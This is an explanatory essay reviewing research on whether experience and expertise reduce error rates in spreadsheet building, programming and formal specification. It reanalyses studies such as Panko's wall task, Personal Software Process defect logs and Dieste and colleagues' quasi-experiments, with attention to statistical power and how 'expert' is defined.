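# Whether expertise and experience reduce human error in building models, code and formal specifications

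## What counts as an error rate, and what counts as expertise

People make errors when they build spreadsheets, write programs or set out rules in formal logic. Researchers have counted these errors for about half a century and usually find a few per hundred cells or lines. A working model has so many cells or lines that even this rate leaves many errors. A common response is to have an expert write the model. Accountants, software firms and people working on AI safety all have an interest in how much this should lower the error rate. Some people in AI safety hope that logicians or safety engineers will write down exactly what an AI system must and must not do.

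A formal specification is a statement in logic or code of what a system must do, precise enough for a machine to check. Many specifications use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. With these, an engineer can require that every request eventually gets a reply, or that a train door stays locked until the train stops. A machine can check a system against the specification, but someone still has to check that the specification matches what its author intended. This second check is called validation.

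Some studies that compare novices with experienced people find no difference, some find a factor of about two, and a few find a large gap. The results differ partly because the people studied differ, but also because the studies use "error rate" and "expert" to mean different things.

### Errors per element and wrong models

The error rate here is the number of errors made per hundred elements written, where an element is a formula cell in a spreadsheet, a line of code in a program or a clause in a specification. Spreadsheet researchers mostly report the cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's cells that contain an error.

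Early spreadsheet studies often reported only the share of spreadsheets with at least one error. Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, called this a "rather blunt measurement" because it ignores both the number of errors and the size of the model. For example, suppose ten people each build the same school trip budget with 20 formula cells, and four of the 200 cells are wrong. The error rate is 2 per hundred cells, but the share of budgets with an error is 40% if the four errors are in different budgets and 10% if they are all in one.

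Size makes the two measures drift further apart. Suppose that each cell goes wrong independently with probability *e*, and that the bottom line draws on *N* cells. The probability of a wrong bottom line is then

P = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

With an error rate of 2% per cell, an ordinary builder has a 33% chance of getting the total wrong in the 20-cell budget. An expert who makes half as many errors has an 18% chance. In a 200-cell budget, those chances rise to 98% and 87%. The expert still makes half as many errors per cell, but a study that reports only the share of wrong models would show that both groups nearly always fail.

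Panko's own experiment shows the same pattern with real people. He asked 72 business students to build a spreadsheet for a bid to build a wall, a task he designed to be simple and to need almost no specialist knowledge. His model solution had 25 cells, which makes 1,800 cells for the whole group. The students made 30 errors, a cell error rate of 1.7%, and 38% of their models were wrong. The formula predicts a little over a third. (The paper also claims that an error rate of 1% over ten or twenty cells makes a wrong result close to certain. It doesn't: the formula gives 10% to 18%, and it takes about 300 cells to reach 95%.)

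Even the error rate depends on the choice of denominator. Thirteen of the 30 errors were errors of logic, such as a wrong formula. They amount to 1.4% of the 936 formula cells, or 0.7% of all the cells. The other 17 were omissions, which may leave no wrong cell to count. Eleven of these came from students who overlooked that each crew had two workers. For the overall rate, Panko divided by the number of cells in his own solution, which he considered a better guide to the size of the problem than the students' sheets. The students broke many of his design rules and generally used fewer cells as a result, so dividing by their cells would have given a higher rate for the same errors.

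### Errors made, errors left and errors found

A builder makes errors, notices and repairs some of them, and hands over the rest. A reviewer then finds some of those. Researchers have counted errors at each of these stages, and have often called the result "the error rate" whichever stage they used.

Newly written programs contain many defects, which are faults that have to be corrected. O'Reilly's *Projecting Defects*, a textbook chapter, puts experienced software engineers at about 5 to 25 defects per hundred lines. Ganssle's *Are You a Superprogrammer?* gives an average of about 12. Programmers catch most of these themselves before passing the code on. In *An Analysis of Code Defect Injection and Removal in PSP*, Vallespir and Nichols (2012) studied the logs of 80 engineers on a course that taught them to record every defect, when they made it and when they removed it. On average, engineers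 found 62% of their coding defects by reviewing their own code, and another 17% when the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, rejected it. The remaining 21% lasted until unit testing, the first trial runs of a finished module. About 40% of the coding defects were syntax errors, such as mistakes in spelling and punctuation, which compilers are good at catching.

So an engineer who makes ten errors per hundred lines may have only two per hundred left before the first test, and both figures describe the same person and the same code. The share that survives also varies with working habits. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, developers typically find about half of their defects in compiling and have to find the rest in testing. The course taught engineers to review their code before they compiled it, which probably explains much of the difference.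 (A log can hold only the defects that somebody eventually noticed, so the true survivors are more numerous in either case.)

Spreadsheet studies have the same problem. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) tabulates the development experiments up to that date. Two experiments with experienced spreadsheet users had error rates of 21% and 9.3%, against 1% to 6% in most of the others. Those two counted errors before the builders had a chance to correct them, and counted only formula cells, while most of the others counted the errors that remained when the builder had finished. A reader who missed these differences could be seriously misled into thinking that experience makes people several times worse.

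Counts by reviewers add another unknown, the detection rate, or the share of existing errors that a reviewer finds. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts it at 60% to 80% for teams that inspect code line by line. If such a team reports two errors per hundred lines, the code had about 2.5 to 3.3. A team with a higher detection rate would have reported more errors in the same code, making the programmers look more error-prone.

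### The usual base rates

Panko gives a normal range of 1 to 5 errors per hundred for simple but nontrivial mental actions, such as doing a calculation or writing a program statement. In 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, the average cell error rate was 3.9%. Four industrial datasets, covering around 10,000 code inspections, range from 1.9% to 3.7% of lines, with the highest figure from 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T. Horner and Symons give a slightly lower figure for software, one to two observable errors per hundred lines over four decades of studies. There may well be a common human limit, as Panko and others infer from the similarity of the spreadsheet and software figures, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the spreadsheet figure counts errors that builders left behind and the industrial figures count errors that inspectors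 found. All of these figures also combine slips (a right plan carried out wrongly), lapses (a step forgotten) and mistakes (a wrong plan).

### Four meanings of "expert"

A leasing company wants to change the program that calculates what it owes on its leases, and it has two candidates for the job. One is an accountant who has worked on leases for twenty years and knows that an option to renew can lengthen a lease for accounting purposes, but has written perhaps a hundred lines of code in that time. The other is a programmer who left university four years ago, scores near the top on programming tests, and has maintained this program since joining the firm, but has never heard of a renewal option.

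The accountant has more experience, meaning time spent doing a kind of work, though it is in accounting and hardly any of it is in programming. The accountant also has domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject the program is about. The programmer has measured skill, meaning a good score on a test of the work itself, and task-specific knowledge, which is familiarity with the particular language, tool, codebase or kind of problem. The programmer's code will probably run smoothly but leave out the renewal options, while the accountant's will include them, quite possibly inside a loop that skips the last lease. Either person could therefore look like the expert in a study, depending on the task used.

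Researchers rarely measure all four. Most go by job title or years, because these are easy to ask about. Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, reviewed several dozen comparisons of programmers at different levels and concluded that neither is a very good proxy for proficiency. In one study he reviewed, years of programming experience had a correlation of only 0.36 with performance on ten program comprehension tasks (1 would be a perfect match). The programmers' own ratings of their experience, on a scale from one to ten, had a higher correlation of 0.54, but another study in the review, a small one, found no correlation between self-assessment and effectiveness. Individuals can also differ enormously, by a ratio of 28 to 1 on one measure in a 1968 debugging experiment.

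Studies also differ in whom they count as experienced. In one of the experiments that Feitelson lists, the experts were teaching assistants on an introductory programming course, and the novices had just finished it. In another, the advanced group consisted of students who had taken at least three programming courses. A reliability handbook from 1983, whose figures Panko reproduces, counts a worker as skilled after six months in the task. One spreadsheet experiment set the threshold at 250 hours of development work. A finding that "experts" did no better under one of these definitions is weak evidence about someone with fifteen years in the job.

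### Comparing groups that nobody assigned

Researchers can't randomly assign people twenty years of experience, so nearly every comparison of novices with experts is a quasi-experiment, a study that compares groups not formed by random assignment. Such groups differ in more than experience. In one study of programming consultants that Feitelson cites, the senior consultants generally held higher degrees than the junior ones, so an advantage for seniority could be an advantage for education. Another study compared 12 students with 9 practitioners. Eight of the students counted as novices and eight of the practitioners as experienced, so the study could hardly separate the effect of working as a practitioner from the effect of years of experience.

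Selection can also distort comparisons between novices and veterans. People who make many errors may leave the profession, which would make veterans look better even if practice had taught them nothing. Or the most careful may get promoted and stop writing code, which would bias the comparison the other way. Who takes part in a study matters too. Feitelson mentions a firm where more than 100 employees agreed to take part, 60 submitted results and 33 of those were usable. Nobody knows whether the 33 were typical.

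A partial remedy is to give everyone the same short task first and use the results as a baseline. This works only if the baseline task differs enough from the main one. Otherwise, as Feitelson points out, the study shows only that people who do well on a test do well on a similar test.

Small groups cause a different problem, because a large difference between them can still fail to be statistically significant. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. When a difference misses that mark, they usually report "no significant difference", which readers tend to take as "no difference". One example is the comparison in Panko's 2000 table that used the wall task and a threshold of 250 hours. Undergraduates had errors in 2.2% of cells, MBA students with little or no development experience in 2.1%, and MBA students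 with considerable experience in 1.1%. The experienced group's rate was about half that of the others, but the differences were not significant, so people can easily take the result to mean that experience doesn't help.

The 17 people in the experienced group wrote 25 cells each, or about 425 in total. Their 1.1% error rate amounts to about five errors, four fewer than the inexperienced MBA students' rate would have produced. If the experienced students had really been no better than the inexperienced ones, a count of five or fewer would still have occurred about one time in eight, so it was right to be cautious about declaring an advantage. It would be just as wrong to declare that there was none. A rough calculation that treats errors as independent shows that the data are consistent with the experienced students having anywhere from one-fifth to one and a half times the error rate of the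 inexperienced ones.

A study would need more than ninety people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true fall in the cell error rate from 2% to 1% on a 25-cell task. It would need even more if errors cluster in the work of a few careless people. Many of the comparisons in Feitelson's review had fewer than twenty.

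## Experienced and inexperienced people building spreadsheets

In an experiment published in *Decision Support Systems* in 1998, Panko and Sprague asked 102 undergraduates and 50 MBA students to each build one spreadsheet for the wall task. Of the 152 models, 35% were wrong, and the overall cell error rate was 2.0%. Panko and Sprague found no significant difference between the groups, even when they singled out the MBA students with at least 250 hours of development experience.

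Practitioners have since taken this to mean that experience doesn't matter. A newsletter from the Society of Actuaries (2008) warned actuaries not to blame the high error rates on inexperienced research subjects, because "error rates were similar for novices and experts". This seems to refer to the wall task, since the newsletter went on to mention a greatly simplified task with a cell error rate of 2%. The experiment is much weaker evidence than the quotation suggests, partly because of the task and the numbers.

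### The wall task

A contractor is bidding to build a wall and offers the customer a choice of lava rock or brick. The wall will be 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick. A crew of two will need three eight-hour days with either material. Each worker earns $10 an hour, and fringe benefits add 20% to wages. Lava rock costs $3 per cubic foot and brick costs $2. The contractor adds 30% to the expected cost as profit.

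Two workers at 24 hours each work 48 hours in total, which costs $480 in wages and $96 in benefits. The wall is 240 cubic feet, so the brick costs $480 and the lava rock $720. With labour and profit added, the bids are $1,373 for brick and $1,685 for lava rock. Someone who forgets the second worker will bid $998 for the brick wall, which is less than the $1,056 it costs to build.

Panko first tried the task on 72 undergraduates, who took it home in a sealed envelope and had 45 minutes to finish. Most of them (63%) thought it was easy, giving it one of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale of difficulty. Those who got it wrong found it no harder than those who got it right.

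Panko used a simple task with almost no specialist content to test whether the high error rates in earlier experiments came from hard problems and from participants who didn't know enough accounting. The task suits that question, but it is a poor test of what experts can do because it removes most of what they might do better. The wall problem lists every item in the bid, so it doesn't help an experienced cost estimator to know which items people tend to leave out. The model has only 25 cells, so an experienced modeller gains little from knowing how to lay out thousands of cells so that a colleague can follow them. Experience with spreadsheets probably also does little to prevent the most common error in Panko's first group, forgetting the second worker, because avoiding it depends on reading a paragraph carefully.

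In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko himself later called the task "especially problematic" because it is so simple that participants make very few errors. If inexperienced people already get 98% of the cells right, experts have little room to do better, and a study needs many participants to detect any improvement.

### What 17 people can show

Kruck and Sheetz, in *Spreadsheet Accuracy Theory*, a review of research and practitioners' advice, give the results by group. Undergraduates got 37% of their models wrong, MBA students with little or no experience 35%, and experienced MBA students 24%. (Panko's own table from 2000 has 35% for the undergraduates, but 37% fits the total better. If 38 undergraduates and 15 MBA students had wrong models, that makes 53, or 35% of 152. The same table sorts only 43 of the 50 MBA students by experience.)

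Kruck and Sheetz also report a significance test comparing the undergraduates with all the MBA students, 30% of whom had a wrong model (p = 0.223). Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 22% of the time. But most of the MBA students whom Panko sorted had little or no development experience, so the test mainly shows whether MBA students do better than undergraduates, and including so many inexperienced people would dilute any benefit of experience.

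Four of the 17 experienced people built a wrong model. The 95% interval for their true error rate, calculated by Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples, runs from about 10% to 47%. The result is reasonably compatible with any rate in that range.

The interval rules out a near-zero error rate among people with a few hundred hours of practice, even on an easy problem. If experienced people got only 5% of such models wrong, there would be less than a 1% chance of four or more failures among 17.

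The experienced students' true rate could be half the undergraduates' 37%. Half would be about 18%, which is well inside the interval, and the expected number of wrong models at that rate is three out of 17. But 37% is inside the interval too. If the experienced students had been no better than the undergraduates, they would still have produced four or fewer wrong models about 19% of the time.

The experiment would also probably have found no significant difference even if experience halved the share of wrong models. With 17 experienced people and 102 undergraduates, a drop from 37% to 18.5% would reach significance only about three times in ten.

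The 250-hour threshold for counting as experienced was also low, since someone working on spreadsheets full time would reach it in about six weeks.

### A harder task with the same kind of students

Panko and Halverson (1996), in *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, gave participants a harder problem, which was to build a projected income statement with 42 cells, half of them formulas. They mainly wanted to compare individuals with teams, but they also gave the task to 49 MBA students to see whether the results held only for undergraduates. Sixteen of the MBA students had more than 250 hours of experience developing and debugging spreadsheets, and these sixteen averaged 630 hours.

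The table below compares the two tasks. The figures for the 33 less experienced MBA students on the income statement come from subtracting the experienced students' figures from the totals, and the intervals again use Wilson's method.

| Task | Group | People | Models wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Undergraduates | 102 | 37% | 28% to 47% |
| Wall | MBA students, little or no experience | 26 | 35% | 19% to 54% |
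| Wall | MBA students, 250 hours or more | 17 | 24% | 10% to 47% |
| Income statement | Undergraduates working alone | 42 | 79% | 64% to 88% |
| Income statement | MBA students, less experienced | 33 | 58% | 41% to 73% |
| Income statement | MBA students, over 250 hours | 16 | 56% | 33% to 77% |

On the income statement, the MBA students did clearly better than the undergraduates, but the experienced MBA students did no better than their classmates. The MBA students' advantage therefore probably didn't come from time spent on spreadsheets. It may have come from knowledge of accounting. Panko and Halverson had kept accounting and finance majors out of the undergraduate group, and the original problem included a capital purchase, which someone who has taken an accounting course is more likely to get right, however few spreadsheets they have built. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in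 Spreadsheet Development*, later dropped that step, which most students had been unable to do.

This is somewhat stronger evidence against a benefit from experience than the wall task. Halving the less experienced group's rate would give 29%, just below the bottom of the experienced group's interval. The evidence is still far from conclusive, because the less experienced group's rate is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. A single step that most people get wrong would also put errors in most models in both groups, hiding any difference in how carefully they did the rest.

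Cell error rates count every error, but the ones Panko and Halverson report are not a safe basis for claiming a large gap between the undergraduates and the MBA students. They give 5.6% for the undergraduates, 1.0% for all the MBA students and 0.9% for the experienced ones, which would make the MBA students more than five times as accurate as the undergraduates. The MBA figures are too low to fit the rest of the data. If 28 of 49 models were wrong, the group made at least 28 errors in 49 × 42 = 2,058 cells, which is 1.4%. The same calculation for the experienced students gives at least 1.3%. Either the printed rates contain a mistake or Panko and Halverson calculated them in some other way.

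The shares of wrong models give a rough substitute. If errors fell independently across the 42 cells, the MBA students' 57% of wrong models would imply a cell error rate of about 2.0%, and the undergraduates' 79% a rate of about 3.6%, a little less than twice as high. This method underestimates the rate when errors cluster in a few people's work. The undergraduates' errors seem to have done so, since their reported rate was 5.6%, so the true gap could be larger.

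The two experiments may not be independent either, because their numbers are so close that some students may have done both tasks. One had 49 MBA students, 16 of them experienced, and the other had 50, at least 17 of them experienced. If the groups overlapped, the table contains even less evidence about experienced people than it appears to.

### Professionals without a comparison group

In 1987, Brown and Gould gave nine experienced spreadsheet developers at IBM three word problems each, which produced 27 spreadsheets. Panko calls these developers highly experienced, and Kruck and Sheetz report that they had one to five years of experience. That was a long time in 1987, since the first spreadsheet program for personal computers came out in 1979. The developers thought the problems were simpler than their usual work, and most spent little time planning before they started building.

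Kruck and Sheetz put the share of wrong spreadsheets at 44%, while Panko puts it at 63%. The higher figure appears to include omissions, which the lower one appears to leave out. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) breaks down the 17 errors that Brown and Gould described. Fifteen led to wrong numbers: eleven errors in formulas, three typing errors and one rounding error. The other two were a misuse of cell protection, which locks cells against changes, and an error in logic. So these developers made most of their errors in writing formulas, the part of the work they had practised most.

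All nine developers made at least one error, but this tells us very little beyond the overall error rate. If each spreadsheet has a 63% chance of being wrong, a developer who builds three has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong, and there is a 63% chance that all nine developers will do so. Even people who are far more careful than average will eventually make an error if they build enough spreadsheets.

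The bigger limitation is that Brown and Gould's experiment included no beginners, so it can't show whether experienced professionals make fewer errors than beginners. Beginners might also have got 44% wrong, or 90%. The experiment does show that experienced professionals make errors on problems they consider easy, and that they can do so while feeling "quite confident", their average rating of their own accuracy.

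Novices from another study make a poor comparison group for Brown and Gould's experiment, because the tasks differed and the share of wrong models depends heavily on model size. Kruck and Sheetz's summary lists 44% wrong models for Brown and Gould and 48% for novice students working at a computer in a 1988 experiment by Hassinen. Brown and Gould's 44% would mean a cell error rate of roughly 1.2% if the IBM problems needed about 50 cells each, but about 0.3%, which would be excellent, if they needed 200. Panko's table lists no cell error rate for Brown and Gould's experiment, so we can't choose between these estimates.

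Cell error rates for other professionals don't settle the question either, because they vary so much. Lerch had 21 experienced users of the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 build six modules each, and they made errors in around a tenth of their formulas. (Panko gives 11.3% in one paper and 9.3% in another.) The formulas contained many references to other rows and columns, some complicated, and Lerch counted errors before the users could correct them. At the other extreme, Hicks studied a capital budget of 3,856 cells that four people had built at NYNEX, a telephone company. A team of three inspected it cell by cell and found errors in 1.2% of the cells.

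Professionals produced both figures, and the higher is more than seven times the lower. Differences in the task and counting method can evidently have a much larger effect than a factor of two from experience. A fair comparison needs experienced and inexperienced people to do the same task under the same conditions, and only Panko and his colleagues come close to that.

Another obstacle is that errors can cluster. Kruck and Sheetz report that all 45 errors in the NYNEX spreadsheet were in five of its 19 modules, with 32 in just two. Clustered errors carry less information than the same number of independent errors, because one misunderstanding may cause many of them. The calculations above treat each person's model as a single unit, which avoids this problem within a model. But a study that compares raw error counts could find a large difference between two groups when only one or two people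 had misunderstood something.

### Why one short model says little about its builder

Panko also looked for signs of expertise within his first group of 72 undergraduates. They rated their own spreadsheet skill at an average of 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and those who made errors rated themselves no differently from those who made none. Panko compared the two groups' answers to 36 questions on experience, confidence and other matters. Only three differed at the usual 5% threshold, and about two would be expected to by chance. None of the three measured prior knowledge.

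Panko suggested that error-making has "a strong random element", and that the people who erred this time might do fine on another spreadsheet. This may well be true, but a 25-cell task would produce the same pattern even if people differed a lot. A careful student who got 1% of cells wrong would have a 22% chance of handing in a model with at least one error, and a careless student who got 3% wrong would have a 53% chance. With one model per person, researchers would often rank these two students in the wrong order or see no difference between them.

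The students were also fairly similar. All were majoring in management information systems, and nearly two-thirds rated themselves in the top three points of the skill scale. The results might have been quite different for a group ranging from beginners to professional modellers.

Having each person build several models would give a much better measure of each builder. Panko recommends this in his paper on methods, along with longer tasks and at least 30 to 50 people in each condition. He also asks for studies of people with different levels of experience, so that spreadsheet research doesn't become "the science of sophomores". The experienced groups, of 16 and 17 people, were about half his recommended minimum.

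Few researchers have taken up the suggestion. Development experiments comparing levels of experience have been very scarce since 2015, and there is no sign of a large one in 2025 or 2026. The direct evidence still comes mainly from business students using spreadsheet software in the 1990s.

Thirty novices and 30 professionals would be enough for a decisive study if each person built ten models the size of the wall task. Each group would then write 7,500 cells. With cell error rates of 2% and 1%, the novices would make about 150 errors and the professionals about 75, a gap that chance would almost never produce, even with a fair amount of clustering. But at 45 minutes per model, each participant would have to give up seven and a half hours, and course credit would not usually persuade professionals with ten years of experience to do that.

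## Years of programming experience and the number of defects

*Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2021) found that developers with at least three years of experience recorded about as many defects as those with less. It used the logs of 1,356 developers who took a course in the Personal Software Process between 1995 and 2006. Software firms have long sent employees on this course, in which everyone writes the same ten programs and logs every defect. The logs of the 80 engineers that Vallespir and Nichols studied come from the same course.

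Other studies of programmers have found that beginners get several times as many programs wrong as advanced students. Differences in how inexperienced the novices were account for most of the disagreement between studies.

### The same ten programs

Each program was about 100 to 200 lines long and took an afternoon. Most were statistical, such as a program to fit a regression line. The developers received the formulas, algorithms, worked numerical examples and required test cases, and they wrote in whichever language they knew best. Nearly all the classes took place in industry, in ten countries.

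A defect was any change that a developer had to make to correct the program after finishing a phase of work such as design or coding. The developers introduced about 92,000 defects in those two phases, an average of 6.8 per program. The programs were 100 to 200 lines long, so this is roughly three to seven defects per hundred lines, a little above the usual base rates.

Shrikanth and colleagues classed anyone with at least three years of experience as an expert, treating three years as about 5,000 hours of programming. They rescaled the defect counts so that the lowest in the data became 0 and the highest apparently became 100. The table gives the median scores for defects made while coding.

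| Language | Under three years | Three years or more |
|---|---|---|
| C# | 3 | 5 |
| Visual Basic | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| Java | 6 | 6 |
| C++ | 6 | 7 |
| All five | 5 | 6 |

These scores are proportional to the numbers of defects if at least one of the more than 13,000 programs had no coding defects, which is very likely. In that case, after allowing for rounding, the experts' median was between 0% and 44% higher than the novices'. If experience had halved the number of defects, the experts would have scored 2 or 3.

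The wall experiment had too few experienced people to rule out that experience halves errors. The course data, from more than a thousand developers who each wrote ten programs, do rule out a halving of recorded defects on these tasks. The statistical test required both significance and a minimum effect size, so it counted the overall difference between 5 and 6 as no difference. In C#, Visual Basic and C, novices ranked significantly better than experts. Shrikanth and colleagues called this result strange and did not explain it.

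One possible explanation is that the developers recorded their own defects. Instructors checked the logs for consistency, and a study of ten developers on the course found that about 5% of the data were wrong, mostly because of mistakes in calculation and copying. But the logs omit defects that nobody noticed, so they understate experts' advantage if experts are better at finding their own errors. A novice who made six errors and noticed five would have a better record than an expert who made six and noticed them all. The required test cases were not extensive, so defects could easily have survived unnoticed.

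The tasks also gave experts little chance to use what they knew. Like the wall task, they came with all the information needed, and nobody had to fit new code into a large existing system. Recent graduates may have had an advantage, because they were more likely to remember what a regression was. The course may also have narrowed the gap, since it taught everyone the same careful habits while the data were being collected.

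The three-year threshold between novices and experts is another weakness, because it could hide a steep improvement early in a career. Suppose that programmers make ten errors per program in their first six months and six per program from then on. If one in six novices is still in those first six months, the novices will average 6.7 errors and the experts 6, and the two groups will have the same median. The threshold could also hide a slow improvement late in a career, because the expert group combines people with three years of experience and people with twenty.

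Programming language made more difference than experience. With design defects included, the median score was 5 for C# and Visual Basic, 8 for C and Java, and 11 for C++. These differences may partly reflect who chose each language, but they can easily distort a comparison of programmers who use different languages. Shrikanth and colleagues did not control for experience with the particular language either. Microsoft released C# in 2002, so most of the C# "experts" must have gained much of their experience in other languages. Still, differences between languages can't be hiding an overall advantage for experts, because the experts' median was no lower than the novices' in any of the five.

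Experience made developers faster in Java and C++, but not in the other three languages. Speed had almost no correlation with the number of coding defects.

The data are also two decades old and come from code people wrote by hand. If an AI assistant drafts the code, an experienced programmer's advantage would have to come mostly from saying what the code should do and checking the result, and the course did not measure either skill.

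### Ten quasi-experiments

Dieste, Aranda and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, avoided the problem of self-recorded defects by running their own tests on every participant's code. They carried out ten quasi-experiments, six at companies in Finland and Estonia and four at universities in Spain and Ecuador.

The paper gives the number of participants as 115 in its introduction and 126 in its conclusion. The researchers collected code from 126 people, 70 in companies and 56 in universities. They left 11 of them out of the main analysis, mostly because those participants had not reported their qualifications or experience.

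After half a day of training in testing tools, each participant had two hours to solve one of two small problems. One was to steer a vehicle around obstacles on a grid, and the other was to keep the score in a game of bowling. The researchers divided the first problem into 11 subtasks with 89 automatic checks, and the second into 13 subtasks with 56 checks. They then scored the quality of each person's code as

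quality = (1/*T*) × Σ (checks passed in subtask *i* ÷ all checks in subtask *i*)

where *T* is the number of subtasks that the person tackled and the sum runs over those subtasks. Someone who tackled four subtasks, passing every check in three of them and half the checks in the fourth, would score 87.5%.

This measures working code directly, but it is not an error rate, because one wrong line can fail a dozen checks or none. The researchers also counted a subtask as tackled only if the code passed at least one of its checks, so a subtask that a programmer got completely wrong did not lower their score. The score therefore leaves out some of the worst errors, which probably inflates weak programmers' scores the most.

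Here are the average quality scores by overall programming experience, with the number of people in brackets.

| Programming experience | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 36% (6) | 59% (5) |
| 2 to 5 years | 60% (25) | 61% (20) |
| 5 to 10 years | 62% (22) | 63% (29) |
| Over 10 years | 0% (1) | 54% (15) |

Students with at least two years of experience did much better than those with less, though only six students had less. There was hardly any trend among the professionals.

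These averages don't account for other differences between the groups. For example, 29 of the 65 professionals who reported their qualifications had no degree in computer science, compared with one of the 55 students. Dieste and colleagues therefore used multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Their twelve factors together explained about a third of the variation in quality. The effects below are in percentage points, and *d* is a standardised effect size, conventionally considered small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8.

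| Factor | Effect on quality | 95% interval | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year of programming in education | +3.6 | 1.2 to 6.0 | 0.59 |
| Each year of programming in industry | +1.1 | −1.0 to 3.1 | 0.21 |
| Each year in industry with the language used | +0.8 | −3.1 to 4.7 | 0.08 |
| Computer science degree | +18.8 | 0.1 to 37.5 | 0.39 |
| Already using the same programming environment | +18.5 | 1.0 to 36.0 | 0.41 |
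| Each step up in experience with the testing tool | +12.4 | −4.4 to 29.2 | 0.29 |
| Each step up in experience of unit testing | −11.3 | −25.7 to 3.1 | −0.31 |
| Professional, not student | +32.4 | 12.8 to 52.1 | 0.65 |
| Specification broken into small steps | +32.0 | 5.5 to 58.4 | 0.47 |

Years of programming during education, a computer science degree and familiarity with the programming environment were associated with better code. Years in industry had no significant effect on code quality or on how much working code people produced. Dieste and colleagues concluded that years of experience are a poor predictor of performance. They suggested that study involves deliberate practice, meaning effort aimed at getting better, while routine work doesn't.

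Their data support a weaker conclusion about experience in industry. The average participant failed about 40% of the checks, so halving the failures would mean gaining 20 points, or two points a year over ten years. That is inside the interval of −1.0 to 3.1 points a year. The data are therefore compatible with ten years in industry halving the share of failed checks, making no difference, or doing slight harm.

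The contrast between education and industry is also uncertain. The two estimates differ by 2.5 points a year, and a rough calculation that treats them as independent suggests that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. Students who keep programming at university for five years are also a selected group, since many weaker ones will have given up.

(Dieste and colleagues put the benefit of three years of academic programming at 12% fewer errors. Their figures actually imply about 11 percentage points more checks passed. For someone failing 40% of the checks, that would be about a quarter fewer failures.)

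The form of the specification had one of the largest effects. Participants who received a description broken into small steps, with hints and examples, averaged 80%, compared with 50% for the rest. Assignment to the two versions was not random across the sites, so part of this gap may have other causes, but it is much larger than any difference between more and less experienced professionals.

The researchers also looked for thresholds, using a procedure that repeatedly splits people into the groups that differ most. Among those with the ordinary specification, the 17 with less than about seven months of industry experience averaged 19%, while the 66 with more averaged 56%. The procedure picks the cut-off that makes the gap largest, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, the split suggests that people learn most of what they will learn on the job about this kind of task in the first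 year.

### Large gaps between beginners and advanced students

Beginners do much worse than even slightly more advanced students. In an experiment by Soloway, Bonar and Ehrlich (1983), which Dieste and colleagues summarise, students planned and wrote a short program. Accuracy was 19% for the novices, who were three-quarters of the way through their first programming course and had already studied the loops they needed. It was 49% for the intermediate students, who were well into a second course, and 83% for the advanced students, who were in the last two years of their degree.

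Soloway and his colleagues didn't define accuracy, but it probably means the share of students who got the program right. If so, 81% of the novices and 17% of the advanced students got it wrong, a ratio of nearly five to one. If the program took ten lines and errors occurred independently in each line, the three groups would have made about 15, 7 and 2 errors per hundred lines.

The errors were probably not independent, because beginners often misunderstand the language itself. Feitelson describes a study by Kahney of recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. Only 3 of 30 novices understood it, compared with 8 of 9 more experienced students, and over half the novices seem to have taken it for an ordinary loop. In a study by Ma and colleagues, only 17% of students at the end of their first year had a consistently workable idea of what happens when a Java program assigns one object variable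 to another. Some of the others still did well in the final exam. Such misunderstandings lead to mistakes rather than slips, and a single one can cause errors in every program that uses the feature.

Wiedenbeck (1985) found a smaller gap between ten experts and ten novices. The experts were about 25% faster and had error rates about 40% lower. Participants had to recognise faulty syntax and say what short, familiar pieces of code did, so the study tested reading code rather than writing it. In their summaries of the study, Dieste and colleagues give the experts 11,000 hours of experience and the novices 200, while Shrikanth and colleagues give 20,000 and 500.

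On either account, the experts had at least forty times as many hours. If errors fell by the same proportion each time a person's hours doubled, a 40% drop over that range would mean 8% or 9% fewer errors per doubling. A programmer going from two years of experience to eight would double twice and make about a sixth fewer errors. This is only an illustration, because two groups of ten can't establish the shape of a learning curve. But it shows that experts can have a real advantage over beginners even if professionals with different amounts of experience differ very little.

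Researchers have used the word "expert" for people with very different amounts of experience. The advanced students studied by Soloway and his colleagues were undergraduates, and most would probably have counted as novices under the three-year threshold. In a 1981 experiment, McKeithen and colleagues found that experts recalled about three times as many lines of a normal program as novices did. Their experts had about 2,000 hours of general programming experience, far short of 5,000, and their novices had none. These studies found large gaps during a period of learning that most of the professionals in the later studies had already completed.

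Studies of working programmers generally find much less benefit from experience. Sheppard and colleagues (1979) tested how well professionals understood and modified programs, and years of programming experience did not correlate with performance on either task. This is consistent with the quasi-experiments, in which professionals' scores did not rise with experience. Selection by employers probably contributes, since someone who can't write a working loop is unlikely to keep a programming job for long.

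An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose everyone makes two slips per hundred lines. Misunderstandings add ten errors for a beginner, one for a programmer with two years of practice and half an error for one with ten years. The totals are 12, 3 and 2.5 errors per hundred lines. The beginner makes four times as many errors as the two-year programmer, who makes only 20% more than the veteran. No study has followed people from their first course to their tenth year on comparable tasks, but this account explains the results better than the view that experience never matters or the view that every extra year helps.

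### Confirmed bugs and automatic warnings

*Evaluating the Impact of Developer Experience on Code Quality* (Lopes, Oliveira and Figueiredo, 2024) reviewed research since 2000 and found 18 studies that compared experience with code quality. Ten linked more experience to better code, three linked it to worse code, and five found no clear relationship.

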